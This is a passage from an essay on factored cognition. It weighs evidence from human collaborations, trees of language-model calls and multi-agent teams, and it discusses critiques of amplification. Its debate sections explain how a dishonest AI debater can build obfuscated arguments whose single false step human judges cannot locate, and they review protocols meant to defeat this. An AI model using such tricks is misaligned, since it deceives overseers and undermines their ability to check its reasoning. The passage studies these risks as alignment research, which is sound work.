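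Real-world examples are limited evidence about factorization. Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, called swapping examples for and against it an "endless and uninteresting game". Still, large groups of volunteers have sometimes attempted problems at the edge of human ability, and their results give some idea of how much more a group can do than its best member alone.

### Kasparov versus the World

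In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a four-month game against anyone who wanted to vote on the moves. The voters, called the World Team, had a day to choose each move, with advice from four strong teenage players. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen argues that the World Team played better than any of its members could have. Much of the credit goes to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who collected the best ideas from the public forum and from grandmasters and kept a public tree of possible moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the team always played the move Krush recommended. An earlier World Team without this kind of coordination had lost badly to the former champion Anatoly Karpov.

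But few of the voters did the analysis. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, put typical turnout at about 5,000, of whom 90 to 95% saw only the advisers' recommendations. A core of 10 to 20 people did the regular unofficial analysis, and the team's wider membership included several grandmasters. One person, Krush, found the game's most admired move, the tenth. Krush and Regan (1999), in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, recount that she showed it to two trainers and studied the position for over a week. The move then narrowly won the vote.

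Voting also produced some bad moves. At move 51, an inferior move narrowly won, and people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. One participant then showed that this was possible by single-handedly supplying 5% of the votes for a move that gave away the queen. At move 58, when the position was already lost in theory, a technical fault delayed Krush's recommendation, and the team chose a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly.

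The team certainly played better than its average member, but it lost to Kasparov. It is hard to tell from one game whether it also played better than its best member. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov only about 150 rating points above Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster who had helped Krush. By the usual formula, a player rated 150 points lower than an opponent is expected to score about 30% against them. The commenter added that having a day for each move removes much of a champion's advantage in fast calculation, and thought that three good grandmasters analysing together would be favourites against Kasparov. If that is right, the thousands of other voters added little to the team's strength.

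### The Polymath project

In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of a blog to help find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem states that if a noughts-and-crosses board has enough dimensions and you fill any fixed share of its cells, the filled cells must include a complete line. The existing proof, from 1991, used advanced tools from other fields, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one.

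The rules called for small contributions and discouraged people from going away to work at length on their own. According to *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, Gowers hoped for a solution "with no single individual having to think all that hard". This resembles HCH, except that there was no time limit and everyone could read everything. Nielsen reports in *Reinventing Discovery* that Gowers announced success after 37 days, during which 27 people had written 800 comments.

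Scientific American's *Project Polymath* reports some disappointment that six people, all professional mathematicians, had done most of the work. Nielsen counted 23 notable mathematical contributors using the project's timeline, which is still a very large number for one proof. The group quickly produced something that no member or outsider had produced before. However, it included Gowers and Terence Tao, who have both won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and nobody knows how long either would have taken alone.

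A later project allows a more direct comparison with an outside expert. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 70 million of each other. ThatsMaths' *Massive Collaboration in Maths* (2019) describes how a Polymath group refined his method and lowered the bound to 4,680. James Maynard, working alone, then beat this with a different method, reaching 600. The group combined the two approaches and lowered the bound to 246.

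*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) notes that several other projects stalled after promising starts, because their first ideas met serious obstacles and too few people kept working. It also describes an unofficial project in which participants examined a claimed proof that P differs from NP, a conjecture about the limits of computation, and reached a strong consensus that the proof's errors were probably beyond repair. The group evaluated a long argument successfully, but experts could read the whole paper and explain in their own words what was missing, which Ought's second expert could not do.

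Larger collaborations have since used software to check each piece. The Equational Theories Project set out to determine which laws of algebra imply which others. *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* reports that the project settled more than 22 million true-or-false questions with proofs in Lean. A wrong step could not pass unnoticed to the next contributor, the way the one-line bug did in the relay. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) attributes the progress to contributors who found structural ideas that helped automated provers settle many cases, so people did not work through the questions one at a time. The project did far more than one person could do by hand, but computers did much of the work.

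### Small trees and deep ones

The successful groups had more time and saw more of the problem than a bounded-time tree allows. Krush had more than a week to study one position, and a Polymath contributor could follow the whole discussion for a month. Their results support the claims that experts can achieve more together than alone and that good coordination helps, but provide little evidence about people who have 15 minutes each and never see the main question.

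Ought's experiments did impose such limits, and the groups mostly did worse than one person with enough time. This is weak evidence against deep trees, because the workers had barely practised, and Ought came to think that finding good ways to split questions takes concentrated effort from a few people. Small trees should also perform badly even if deep ones work. When one person can keep a whole problem in mind, splitting it adds the work of writing and reading messages and gains almost nothing. The advantage should appear on problems too large for any one person, which need large trees.

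But nobody has yet shown that advantage with human workers. Ought hoped that a tree of depth 5 would judge claims more reliably than one of depth 2, but it did not report building a tree that deep. If each extra level adds more misunderstandings than it removes, deep trees will fail for the same reasons as shallow ones.

Human experiments are unlikely to settle the matter. In 2019, Ought's participants together worked at least 150 hours a week. The tree that evaluates a logical formula with 20 variables needs about 524,000 hours of work, which would take them 67 years at 150 hours a week.

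## Do trees of model calls outperform a single call?

Language models can do a million short tasks quickly and fairly cheaply, so researchers can now build much larger trees than Ought could with human participants.

A tree of calls may outperform a single call to the same model only because it uses more computation. In that case, one longer call or repeated independent calls might do equally well with the same computation. A tree may also reduce errors on steps the model can already do, or solve problems that no realistic number of single calls would solve. Only the last of these gains would raise the performance ceiling, and few experiments separate it from the others.

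### Summarising a book in pieces

GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, got around this with a tree:

1. A fixed program cuts the book into passages.
2. The model summarises each passage, with its earlier summaries as context.
3. The model summarises groups of these summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book.

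People who trained the model at the higher levels had to read only the summaries from the level below. If they had read whole books instead, each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much.

Wu and colleagues trained one version by behaviour cloning, on summaries that paid labellers wrote for individual nodes of the tree. They trained another by reinforcement learning, on the labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books, wrote their own summaries and rated the others from 1 to 7. At 175 billion parameters, the version trained on preferences was clearly better than the cloned one. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, as did some human summaries, but the human summaries were much better on average.

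The study also ran a test that was too expensive for the study of Reddit summaries. The same labellers wrote careful demonstrations and compared pairs of summaries, all for single passages. With a smaller model, 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 demonstrations. But 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 demonstrations, and a comparison took only a third as long to collect as a demonstration. Careless demonstrators therefore don't fully explain the advantage of rewards over imitation.

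Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level of the tree, because mistakes at lower levels carried over into higher ones. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, mistook this for a marriage proposal. The tree let the model summarize a book too long for a single call, but a person who read the whole book still wrote a better summary.

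### Inspecting single steps

Ought later used models as the workers in its trees. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers improved a tree by finding the step that failed. For example, a program for describing the placebo in a medical trial might first ask a model to find the relevant section of the paper and then ask it to describe the placebo. If the answer was wrong, a developer checked the record of calls to see whether the model had picked the wrong section or misread the right one. The developer could then change that step, perhaps by having the model list the experiments and asking about each one separately.

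| Task | Accuracy with a simpler method | Accuracy after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judge how well participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These scores come from papers that the developers had not used for tuning. According to Reppert and colleagues, most of the improvement came from helping the model use long texts. The developers designed the splits and could check them against correct answers, so the trees also contain considerable human insight. The team expected that, without better tools for building such trees, training on final results would "eventually crush" this approach on performance.

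### A million steps without a mistake

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 1,000-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) addresses this problem by voting on every step. Its system, MAKER, samples answers to each step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

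Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to one particular wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. In any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, it receives k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and multiplies the probability by ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. Every losing sequence is the mirror image of a winning one, so this factor is also the ratio of the total probability of losing to that of winning. Therefore

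P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the probability of getting all s steps right is this number to the power s. For p = 0.99:

| Lead required (k) | Errors per step | All of 1,000 steps right | All of 1,048,575 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 90% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99.999% | 98.9% |

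Reaching a lead of four votes takes about 4.1 votes per step on average, because the votes nearly always agree. Voting on whole solutions would take far more computation, because on average only about one in 23,000 attempts at the 1,000-step task would be correct.

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time could usually solve it in one go with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

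MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that makes roughly one error per thousand steps on this puzzle, and required a lead of three. With an error rate of exactly one in a thousand, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a run without errors, and the actual run had none. MAKER also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong and their errors tended to fall on the same steps.

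At that error rate, a single unbroken attempt would succeed less than once in 10⁴⁵⁵ tries, so no realistic number of single attempts could match the tree. But every prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, and a careful person with the same instructions, making one move per second, could finish in 12 days. MAKER therefore overcame the limit on how long a model can work without a mistake, but needed no insight that a single call lacked.

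As with the chess players, voting lowers accuracy where the most common answer is wrong. If a model has a 40% chance of getting a step right, requiring the winning answer to lead by four votes cuts that chance to 16%, and one such step can ruin the whole task. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues had models propose ways to split the multiplication of large numbers and vote on the proposals. They called the results promising.

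### A model that calls itself

In strong HCH, a person can use a pointer to pass on a book without reading it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives a language model much the same ability. A Python program stores the whole input, and the model at first sees only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code that opens parts of the input, sends questions about them to other model calls and stores the replies. At recursion depth 0, the model can run code but cannot call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can make further calls.

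The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5 mini answering the calls.

| Method | Questions about a codebase | Questions about 1,000 documents | Classifying and counting entries | Finding pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Depth 0 | 58 | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62 | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
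| Depth 2 | 66 | 92 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

A single GPT-5 call scored zero on the 1,000 documents because they were far too long to read at once. The pairs task is better evidence for recursion because its input fits easily into one call. The model has to consider nearly every pair of entries, and a single call almost always failed. Depth 3 cost $0.39 per question and a single call $0.16, so the same money would have bought only two or three single attempts. However, more than half of the improvement appeared at depth 0, where the model could only run code. The task also had just 20 questions.

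Deeper trees sometimes did worse. The score of Qwen3-Coder, which made more programming errors, fell from 48 at depth 1 to 32 at depth 3 on the counting task. Errors in its code spoiled its output, and the models it called made the same kind of errors.

Performance also depended on how the problems were divided. On LongCoT-mini, a test of long problems with linked parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% with a single call and 50.6% at depth 1. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93%, but its mathematics score fell from 26% to 5.6%. With hints about how to divide the problems, it scored 32% in mathematics and 65.6% overall, so it could evidently use a good division that it had not found by itself.

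### Large teams of agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a famous open problem asked whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can.

OpenAI's researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. Agents could message others in their group. The researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to combine the best ideas from different groups and pass them on. The proof took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

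The team of 10,000 agents did something that no person had managed in about 90 years, but this does not show that the agents needed to work together. OpenAI's account does not compare the team with 10,000 agents working separately on the same budget, and the researchers switched to a further-trained model during the run. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's October results, most of which came from single agents, each used too little computation to have come from another 10,000-agent swarm.

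Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem looks more like factored cognition. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, and Anthropic wanted a proof that a computer could check in full. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done. The agents succeeded once they had a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so that any agent could find a piece that was ready to prove. Dozens of agents and one researcher finished in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens.

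In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) then repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, without a special graph or a researcher directing them. One agent led and the other 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens. At 100 tokens per second, one agent would need about 230 days to write that many.

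The researchers had supplied 59 intermediate statements and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, and the overall argument came from human mathematicians. Like MAKER, the system mostly carried out a known plan, though each part was much harder than moving a disk.

### One agent with the same budget

Smaller experiments allow fairer comparisons, and teams often do badly in them. *PACE* (2026) pooled 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the baseline sampled several answers or had a matched budget. Teams did no better than the baseline in 74% of them, and their accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower on average. In the 114 comparisons with matched budgets, the average gap was only 1.2 points. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a three-role team only tied with one agent, even when the team had two to three times as much computation.

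*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) explains this with a result from information theory. An agent that sees only a message about a document cannot learn more about the document than the message contains. A single agent that made perfect use of the whole document would therefore have at least as much information as a team. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that required combining several facts. But models use very long inputs imperfectly, so by the same reasoning teams can catch up on those inputs. The results for Recursive Language Models fit this prediction.

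Teams of agents do better in some comparisons. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate between agents scored 1.3 points higher than voting among one model's answers with similar compute. A mixture of different models gained 2.7 points.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) studies when to divide a fixed budget B among N agents instead of giving it all to one. Suppose that an agent's edge over a coin toss on a yes-or-no question is small and grows as xᵝ with its budget x. If the agents vote independently, the strength of their combined signal relative to the noise is proportional to

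√N × (B/N)ᵝ = Bᵝ × N^(1/2 − β)

Dividing the budget therefore helps if β is below 1/2, that is, if quadrupling one agent's computation less than doubles its edge. Shared mistakes and the overhead of sending messages reduce the benefit. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* reports that the benefit also shrinks as the model becomes more able, and identifies a level of ability above which extra agents rarely help. On two tests of programming and computer use, this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the configurations checked.

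Splitting can also make better use of a large budget of calls than repeated attempts do. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents wrote programs together with proofs that the programs were correct. A system that divided the proofs into subgoals kept benefiting from more calls up to about 1,200, after which it was better to start a second, independent copy. For agents that worked sequentially, that point came at about 22 calls.

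*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) comes closest to testing whether a more elaborate system can solve anything that a simple one cannot. Its best system, which used Lean to check its proofs, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. A basic agent that just alternated between writing a proof and checking it solved the same nine, but needed more computation on the hardest ones.

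### What carries over to copies of people

The arithmetic of voting applies to people as well as models. In the tree that evaluated a logical formula, one mistake per million tasks left a 12% chance of a perfect run. If new copies kept answering each task until one answer was two votes ahead, that chance would rise above 99.999%, with about twice the work. This assumes that the copies make independent mistakes, but copies of one person may tend to make the same ones.

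Trees helped models most when the input was too long for one call to use well. Someone with 15 minutes can read much less than GPT-5 can, so a tree might help such people even more. The tree would then outperform one person with 15 minutes, which is much easier than outperforming a person with a year to spend on the problem.

The experiments are less encouraging about finding the splits. People supplied the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, the steps for reading medical papers and the milestones for Fermat's Last Theorem. Human hints improved GPT-5.2's splits, so the copies in HCH might be better than current models at finding them, but the people who wrote those hints could see the whole problem.

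Nearly all of these models were also trained with rewards after they learned to imitate text. Their habits of checking work, trying another approach and leaving usable notes may come partly from that training, as R1-Zero's habit of rechecking its reasoning did, so their success is not evidence that pure imitators could do the same. The closest example of a tree of pure imitators is the version of GPT-3 that learned to summarise books by copying the labellers. It did worse than the reward-trained version and much worse than people who had read the books, although GPT-3 is a weak model by current standards.

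## Which tasks resist being split among people?

In most successful trees of model calls, someone who understood the whole task had already worked out how to divide it. Critics of HCH point to tasks for which nobody could do that. Some think no tree of people could manage these tasks, however large. Others think a tree could, but would need so many resources that its builders would fall far behind anyone who trained AI in the usual way.

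### Can people who lack a concept acquire it together?

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long list of challenges to Christiano's plan for amplification, and Christiano replied to many of them. One challenge concerns Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives (how fast a slope is itself changing). Yudkowsky asks how any number of copies of a worker could invent this method if the worker starts out knowing only arithmetic and each copy stops after a day, by which time it can understand algebra. Some mathematical ideas have everyday equivalents that a short message can convey, such as acceleration for second derivatives. Yudkowsky sees no equivalent for Hessian-free optimisation that would let someone without calculus use it in a design, and he thinks such a person would be very unlikely to come up with one even if it existed.

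The workers could still succeed by carrying out, symbol by symbol, a program that understands calculus. Hubinger's proofs about HCH rely on this kind of strategy. Yudkowsky objects that this would defeat the purpose of using people. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside could not use it to order the dish they like. Similarly, good people who carry out a program they don't understand can't influence whether its results are good.

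Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can together run a process with bad aims, and said that amplification works only if it adds ability without introducing bad aims. He also agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time. But he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each of them had only a short time. In other words, he thought humans are above the threshold for universal reasoning. Yudkowsky doubted this for short-lived workers, and was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

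The objection depends heavily on the copies' short lives. Yudkowsky thought that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. As he understood the plan, each copy got only a day because every training example is a complete session of human work, and month-long sessions would yield too few examples. The one-day limit therefore comes from a practical constraint on training. But for one-day copies, the objection is one of principle, because adding more of them would not help.

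Christiano's proposal for settling it was to find simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results, and then run the experiment. With human participants, one could recruit people who know algebra but have never met calculus, and give each of them a day with the notes of everyone before them. The group's task might be to find the shape of a hanging chain. If the notes were still improving after 50 days, that would be good evidence for Christiano. If later participants spent their whole day reading, as some of Ought's relay programmers did, it would favour Yudkowsky. Interviews could show whether participants understood the method or were only following instructions. (Byrnes's proposed test, in which a model has to learn linear algebra from textbooks, is close to a machine version of this.)

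Yudkowsky also argued that a faithful copy is harder to build than a superior player. For example, a program that scholars could not tell from Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, would be a greater achievement than one that beat him. Christiano agreed, and for that reason did not want the plan to depend on perfect imitation. They also agreed that a large slowdown would be a problem. One version of the plan, as Yudkowsky understood it, needed a million separate predictors to check one another. Christiano said that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and that even a tenfold one would be close to hopeless, so by that standard the plan could fail because it was too slow, even if it were possible in principle.

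### Skill that nobody can put into words

Christiano himself has used an example that poses a problem for trees of people. Suppose there are large bodies of text in English and in Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, but no translations and nobody who speaks both. A network trained to predict both kinds of text becomes fluent in each and probably learns much of what it would need to translate.

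Suppose the Klingon text has a billion words, and a verb ending that marks hearsay appears once in every million. The network trains on it 1,000 times. Each time, gradient descent changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and the changes add up. Nobody has to notice the ending or think of hearsay.

In a tree, a person with 15 minutes can read about 5,000 words, so 200,000 people could read everything once, which is a small number by the standards of HCH. But each reader has only a 0.5% chance of seeing the ending, and those who do will usually see it once and have no reason to mention it. If the people can use pointers, they can have all 1,000 sentences collected and compared, but only after someone suspects that the ending means something. Fluent translation depends on a huge number of regularities like this one, and many are matters of degree,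 such as a word that sounds slightly rude after certain others.

Asking a language model for the translation an expert would write does not obviously help. At best, the model predicts what human researchers would conclude after studying Klingon.

Wei Dai used translation to argue that relying on splitting tasks could make a developer less competitive. Even if a large enough tree could do anything, imitative amplification also needs a model that can learn each step. In 2018, networks could learn to translate, but they could not learn to do linguistics well enough to work out a language's rules and translate from them. A developer who relied on splitting might therefore have to wait for the harder ability while everyone else was already using the easier one. Dai also worried that splitting could affect motives. Christiano's plan depends on people having a sense of what it means to help a user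 while leaving the user in control. If that sense is partly trained intuition, it may be lost when a job is split into small pieces.

A tree of people could avoid this by running gradient descent by hand, with each person doing a little arithmetic. The result would be an ordinary neural network that nobody in the tree understood, and Yudkowsky's point about the Chinese Room would apply to it. The translation example therefore doesn't prove that HCH has a ceiling on ability, though there may be a ceiling on the work people can do while still understanding it.

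### Turning data into a guide

In 2020, Christiano proposed a way to close this gap, called "learning the prior". The idea is to search for a guide that people can read and that contains the lessons of a dataset too large for them to study. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Write D for the labelled data, with examples x and labels y, and z for a possible guide. The best guide, z*, is the one that maximises

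log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summing over all (x, y) in D

Prior(z) is how plausible a person finds the guide before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person would give to label y for example x if they assumed the guide was true. Richard Ngo, commenting on Barnes's essay, found it helpful to think of D as the past, the new cases as the future, and z as a guide to reasoning about the future.

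Barnes's example is recognising breeds of dog. Suppose D has 100 photographs of huskies, all taken in snow, while some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. One guide describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another says that a husky is any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half. If a person following either guide gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the log probabilities sum to 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5 for both, so the guides fit the data equally well. A neural network might learn either rule. But if people find the first guide 1,000 times as plausible, its total score is higher by ln 1,000, or 6.9.

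Strong evidence can also outweigh what people expect. Suppose people consider a strange guide a million times less plausible than the obvious one, but it raises the probability of each of 100 labels from 0.5 to 0.9. The strange guide loses 13.8 on the first term and gains 100 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 58.8 on the second. People would then be using a rule that none of them would have believed beforehand, so the method can take them beyond what they already knew.

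The training goes as follows:

1. People judge how plausible various guides are, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People judge how likely various labels are if a given guide is true, and a second model learns to predict that.
3. A search uses both models to look for the guide with the highest total. As the search moves to new kinds of guide, people judge some of those too, so that neither model has to work far from its training examples.
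4. People use the winning guide to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns to label the rest as they would.

The networks only fill in cases like the ones people have just judged. The people decide how a rule learned from photographs of snow applies to grass.

Barnes describes this as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is hard because text has no gradient to follow. Some knowledge may also not fit into text at all. Barnes gives the example of a blind person labelling photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to detect edges by doing sums on individual pixels. Giving that person a trained network with notes attached, such as "this neuron detects floppy ears", would be far easier. People could then reject a network in which the supposed husky detector responds mainly to the snow detector. But for something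 like protein folding, nobody knows what notes would let a person understand the network.

Christiano came to expect that the guide would need to be about as large as the network it competes with, and to look a lot like that network's weights. He admitted that this might only restate the original problem. Nobody could read such a guide alone, so people would need amplification or debate to use it. The proposal would then depend on splitting up the work of reading the guide, if not the work of discovering it.

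If every skill that a network can learn has some guide that people can use, tacit skill only adds work. If some skills have no such guide, tacit skill limits any system that keeps people in charge of the reasoning. To test this fairly, researchers could choose a subject in which networks already outperform experts, search for the best guide, and let people with assistants use it on new cases. They could then directly measure how much of the gap between the experts and the network these people close. For translation, researchers could use a rare real language, give the tree only untranslated text, and reserve the language's few bilingual speakers to mark the results.

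### Flaws that nobody can find

People may also be unable to check work that someone else has split up. In debate, a method related to amplification, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a person judges between them. Each debater supports a claim with smaller claims, which form a tree, and the debate follows one path down the tree until it reaches a claim simple enough to judge. The person never reads the whole tree. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is necessary because a computation that can be written briefly in a form an AI can follow may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

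Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the error. They call this an obfuscated argument. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X, and none above X (excluding the number itself). The honest debater can quickly prove that the number is not prime, so one of the two claims must be false. But knowing which one would narrow down the factors, and repeating this for other values of X would factor the number, which nobody can do.

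There is a general recipe. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims

(1) A, and (2) if A, then F.

The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. To defend the first claim, the debater picks another uncertain statement B, and claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". When A is false, exactly one of these is false, depending on whether B is true. The debater can split the second claim in the same way. After 20 rounds the argument has 1,048,576 pieces, and only one of them is false. Someone who checks 1,000 at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. The honest debater can say only that each piece has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

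Dishonest arguments like this can look the same as honest ones. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA trick would fool anyone for long, but for every physics question they were studying, they built arguments they could not tell from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long, and a few errors can ruin them. Two honest examples already had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument tree written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If 60 independent steps are each 99% likely to be correct, the whole argument is only about 55% likely to be correct.

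Earlier theory suggested that debate could settle any question in PSPACE, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano now think people can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

The obfuscation problem also arises in HCH, even though nobody in it is trying to deceive anyone. Barnes explained that the equivalent in amplification is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. If the model answers them anyway, the result looks like that of a good split, and only unpacking the entire tree would reveal the difference. An ideal HCH unpacks the entire tree, so obfuscation doesn't affect it. For a trained model that has to stand in for the tree, the amount of checking required can grow exponentially.

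### What prover-estimator debate proves

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks one of Bob's estimates that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues from that subclaim, and in the last round a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Each time Alice is right about the direction of an error, she earns points in proportion to its size.

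Suppose Alice has split a false claim into q subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to pick the false one. Under the new rules, he can give every subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q and she gains very little.

The theorem has two halves. If Alice is honest and the conditions below hold, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the tree and ρ measures how fragile her argument is. And whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to

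P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small number that Bob can reduce by doing more computation. An Alice who is right 60% of the time can therefore earn only about 60% of what an honest one is sure of, and training for payoff should favour correct answers. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, and a revision of July 2026 corrects it.

Honest Alice must be able to answer every subquestion correctly, and her argument must be stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Without stability, a dishonest Bob could be badly wrong about the main claim while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, so the protocol gives up some true answers for safety. Bob's computation also includes a factor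 of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, about a billion when q is ten, so the method can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to pursue. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on don't count, so one random pick exposes her at least a quarter of the time, and ten picks expose her about 94% of the time. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single bad one would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The difference grows quickly when each subclaim rests on further subclaims:

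| How each claim depends on its parts | ρ | Debates needed for three levels, roughly ρ³ | Pieces in the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 papers, with two thirds in favour | about 4 | 64 | 970,299 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 in favour | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| All of 100 steps must be right | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last row describes an ordinary mathematical proof, for which debate saves no work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for those parts. In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers needs at least about ρᵈ queries. Fragile arguments therefore require that many queries unless a protocol can use something about how people reach their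 judgements.

These theorems are about computation, but AI's advantage may not be computational. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI system is more likely to be ahead because it has learned facts about the world that people have not. This raises the problem of Klingon again. They also study debaters who must learn what is true from the judge's verdicts. They find that k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k, where d is the total number of mistakes the best learner makes with a perfect judge. In ordinary learning from labels, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes.

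Human judges seem to benefit from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs and found that less confident judges gained more. This result is encouraging about judges, but it does not show whether debaters can find a hidden flaw. To test that, experts could build arguments for false claims without knowing where the error lies, mix them with honest arguments of the same length, and ask equally good experts to tell them apart. Barnes said in the discussion of the 2020 results that nobody had done this systematically. The experiment would mainly measure how accuracy changes as the arguments get longer.

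### Would a very large group stay competent?

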